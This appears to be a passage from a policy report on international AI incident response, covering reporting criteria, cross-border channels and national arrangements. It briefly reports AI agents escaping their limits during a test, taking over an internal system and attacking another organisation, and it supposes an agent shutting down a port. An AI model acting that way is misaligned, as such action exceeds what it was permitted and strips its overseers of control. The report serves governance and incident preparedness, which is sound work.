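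These databases and forms help people learn about an incident, but someone still has to contain it. That is harder when the victim, the model's developer and the computers running the model are in three different countries. On 4 December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries discussed the problem at a closed session of the Athens Roundtable, an annual meeting on AI and law held in London that year. They came from governments, AI companies, universities, civil society and bodies including the OECD and UNESCO.

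The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, the organiser's account of the session, describes response capacity as existing "on paper only". Many organisations have plans that their staff have never practised, whereas practice exercises are compulsory and routine in aviation and nuclear power. Events the following summer fit this description. When the alert of 27 June came in, OpenAI's on-call staff advised letting the test continue. An exercise in which agents escape their limits might have prepared them to decide otherwise.

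The participants also found that technical expertise and enforcement powers belong to different bodies. Several countries have set up national AI institutes, which have technical experts but no authority to punish companies. Companies give these institutes early access to models voluntarily, and might stop if the institutes became enforcers. Regulators can enforce the law but often can't interpret a technical report. The Future Society recommends formal links between the two, so that an institute could explain a report to a regulator without taking on enforcement powers.

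Most participants wanted common definitions and reporting standards across borders. Others objected that countries differ too much in resources and risk tolerance. The recommendations, which did not need everyone's agreement, call for connecting national systems without making them identical, and for secure channels for incidents that affect several countries. Under this approach, California could keep its 15-day deadline and the EU its shorter ones, as long as both asked for the same basic facts.

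### When to alert other countries

A secure channel is of little use unless officials know when to use it. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, propose eight criteria and describe trying them out on real incidents. Put as questions, they are:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Is it within scope? (Military uses, for example, are not.)
3. Does it involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control?
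4. Should officials judge it alone or as part of a pattern of related events?
5. How severe is the harm, on a scale of five levels?
6. Do countries need to work together to stop it spreading?
7. Has it caused irreversible harm that reaches beyond the country where it happened?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a poorly controlled risk that other developers or countries share?

A yes to the third question triggers an international response at once, before anyone has confirmed harm. A yes to the eighth and last question is grounds for an alert. For the takeover of OpenAI's internal system on 5 July, the answer to the third question would probably have been yes. The answer to the eighth would very likely have been yes too, because agents at other companies could behave in the same way. An alert that day would have come six days before the attack on Hugging Face.

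Gomez and Machado compared their criteria with the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 and found three features that could cause officials to miss serious incidents. The first is waiting for proof of harm. California counts the theft of a model's weights as an incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result, but the developer that discovers the theft will seldom see what the thief does next. By the time a death abroad can be traced to the stolen model, it will be too late for other countries to prepare.

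The second problem is judging each event alone. If a foreign government uses five companies' models to spread propaganda, each company may see only a few suspicious accounts. Some influence campaigns left no sign in any developer's systems, and only intelligence agencies and journalists detected them. Someone therefore has to combine reports from different companies with information from outside the industry. No duty in the survey of twenty jurisdictions requires this.

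The third is a threshold that only a lawyer can apply. Deciding whether an incident breaches EU law on fundamental rights may take weeks. Gomez and Machado suggest agreeing in advance on something quick to measure. They admit their own criteria have a similar weakness, because nobody has a good scale for psychological harm or manipulation. The criteria seem most usable for stolen weights and runaway agents, where officials can decide from a few facts.

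### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. A direct line makes sense because the two countries train most of the leading models. It would be especially useful if an AI agent attacked a power company in one country and that country's government suspected a deliberate attack by the other. A prompt message that a company had lost control of a test could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding.

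But officials can pass on only what they know. The American government had no compulsory federal reporting rule by mid-November, so if a developer did not report an incident to Washington, Washington would have nothing to tell Beijing. The two governments would also have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. Gomez and Machado's third criterion offers a short list, though stolen weights would be difficult to discuss because each government might suspect the other of the theft. Lost control of an agent would be a better starting point, because both have an interest in hearing about it early. Other countries would need a channel of their own.

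### What 24 countries have in place

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, has the most detailed comparison of national arrangements. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and Chinese companies and universities contributed heavily to the report, as did researchers from Britain and elsewhere. The report covers public evidence from 24 countries up to the end of August and places each country in one of five tiers for each of 22 kinds of arrangement. It treats the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements".

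| Arrangement | Countries in the top two tiers, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring AI risks | 16 |
| Taking part in international bodies and standards | 14 |
| Exchanging warnings and holding exercises across borders | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | 6 |

Twice as many countries take part in international discussions as have working ways to warn one another. The second tier for incident reporting requires an official channel for AI incidents, a legal duty to report them and published evidence that officials have handled at least one. The top tier also requires formal arrangements for passing information on, plus either coverage of near misses or an official response to incidents in public databases.

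A country can therefore reach the top tier without asking anyone to report near misses, so the number that collect them may be lower than six. The test for cross-border exchange is similarly loose. A country that has never warned another about a real incident still qualifies for the second tier if it has joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario and has either signed a sharing agreement or issued joint guidance.

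These results may also understate what some governments have in place. The writers recorded a "no" when they found no public evidence, so they would have missed a confidential arrangement between two security agencies. They chose the 24 countries partly because information was available, and warn against applying the results to others. Still, the survey of twenty middle powers found similar gaps. Eight of them had no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates.

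### Whether anyone can demand an answer

The WHO can ask a government to verify a report of an outbreak and expect a reply within 24 hours. No intergovernmental body appears to have a similar power to question states or developers about AI incidents. The OECD collects news about AI incidents and offers a form for reporting them. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI, which released a preliminary report in July 2026, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva that month. Both can inform governments, but they are far from being able to provide an emergency service.

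The national institutes have their own network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members test models together and compare methods. The Future Society would like the network to help write common reporting standards, which fits its expertise. The network would be a much poorer fit for the power to demand answers, for the same reason that the institutes avoid enforcement at home.

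A newer candidate is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed to found in Shanghai in July 2026. Its stated purposes include safe and fair AI development. A statement from the conference held at the same time called for international crisis-management mechanisms where necessary, which is much weaker than a duty to answer questions within a day.

The European Commission comes closest, because it can require information from developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU. It has this power as the regulator of the EU market, and a country outside the EU cannot use it to get answers about an incident at home.

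The WHO's rule would also be harder to apply to AI than to disease. When the WHO asks about a cluster of pneumonia, the government can usually ask its own hospitals. If a Brazilian newspaper reported that an American company's agent had shut down a port, and an international body asked the US government whether this was true, American officials would have to ask the company, which would hold the logs. Without a domestic law requiring it to answer, the company could decline.

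Even then the question would have some value, because the body could tell other governments that its question went unanswered, and ports elsewhere could check whether they used the same agent. But to answer, the developer's country would need a law that let officials obtain the records in time. Most of the countries in both surveys that lack a reporting duty would have to start by passing such a law.
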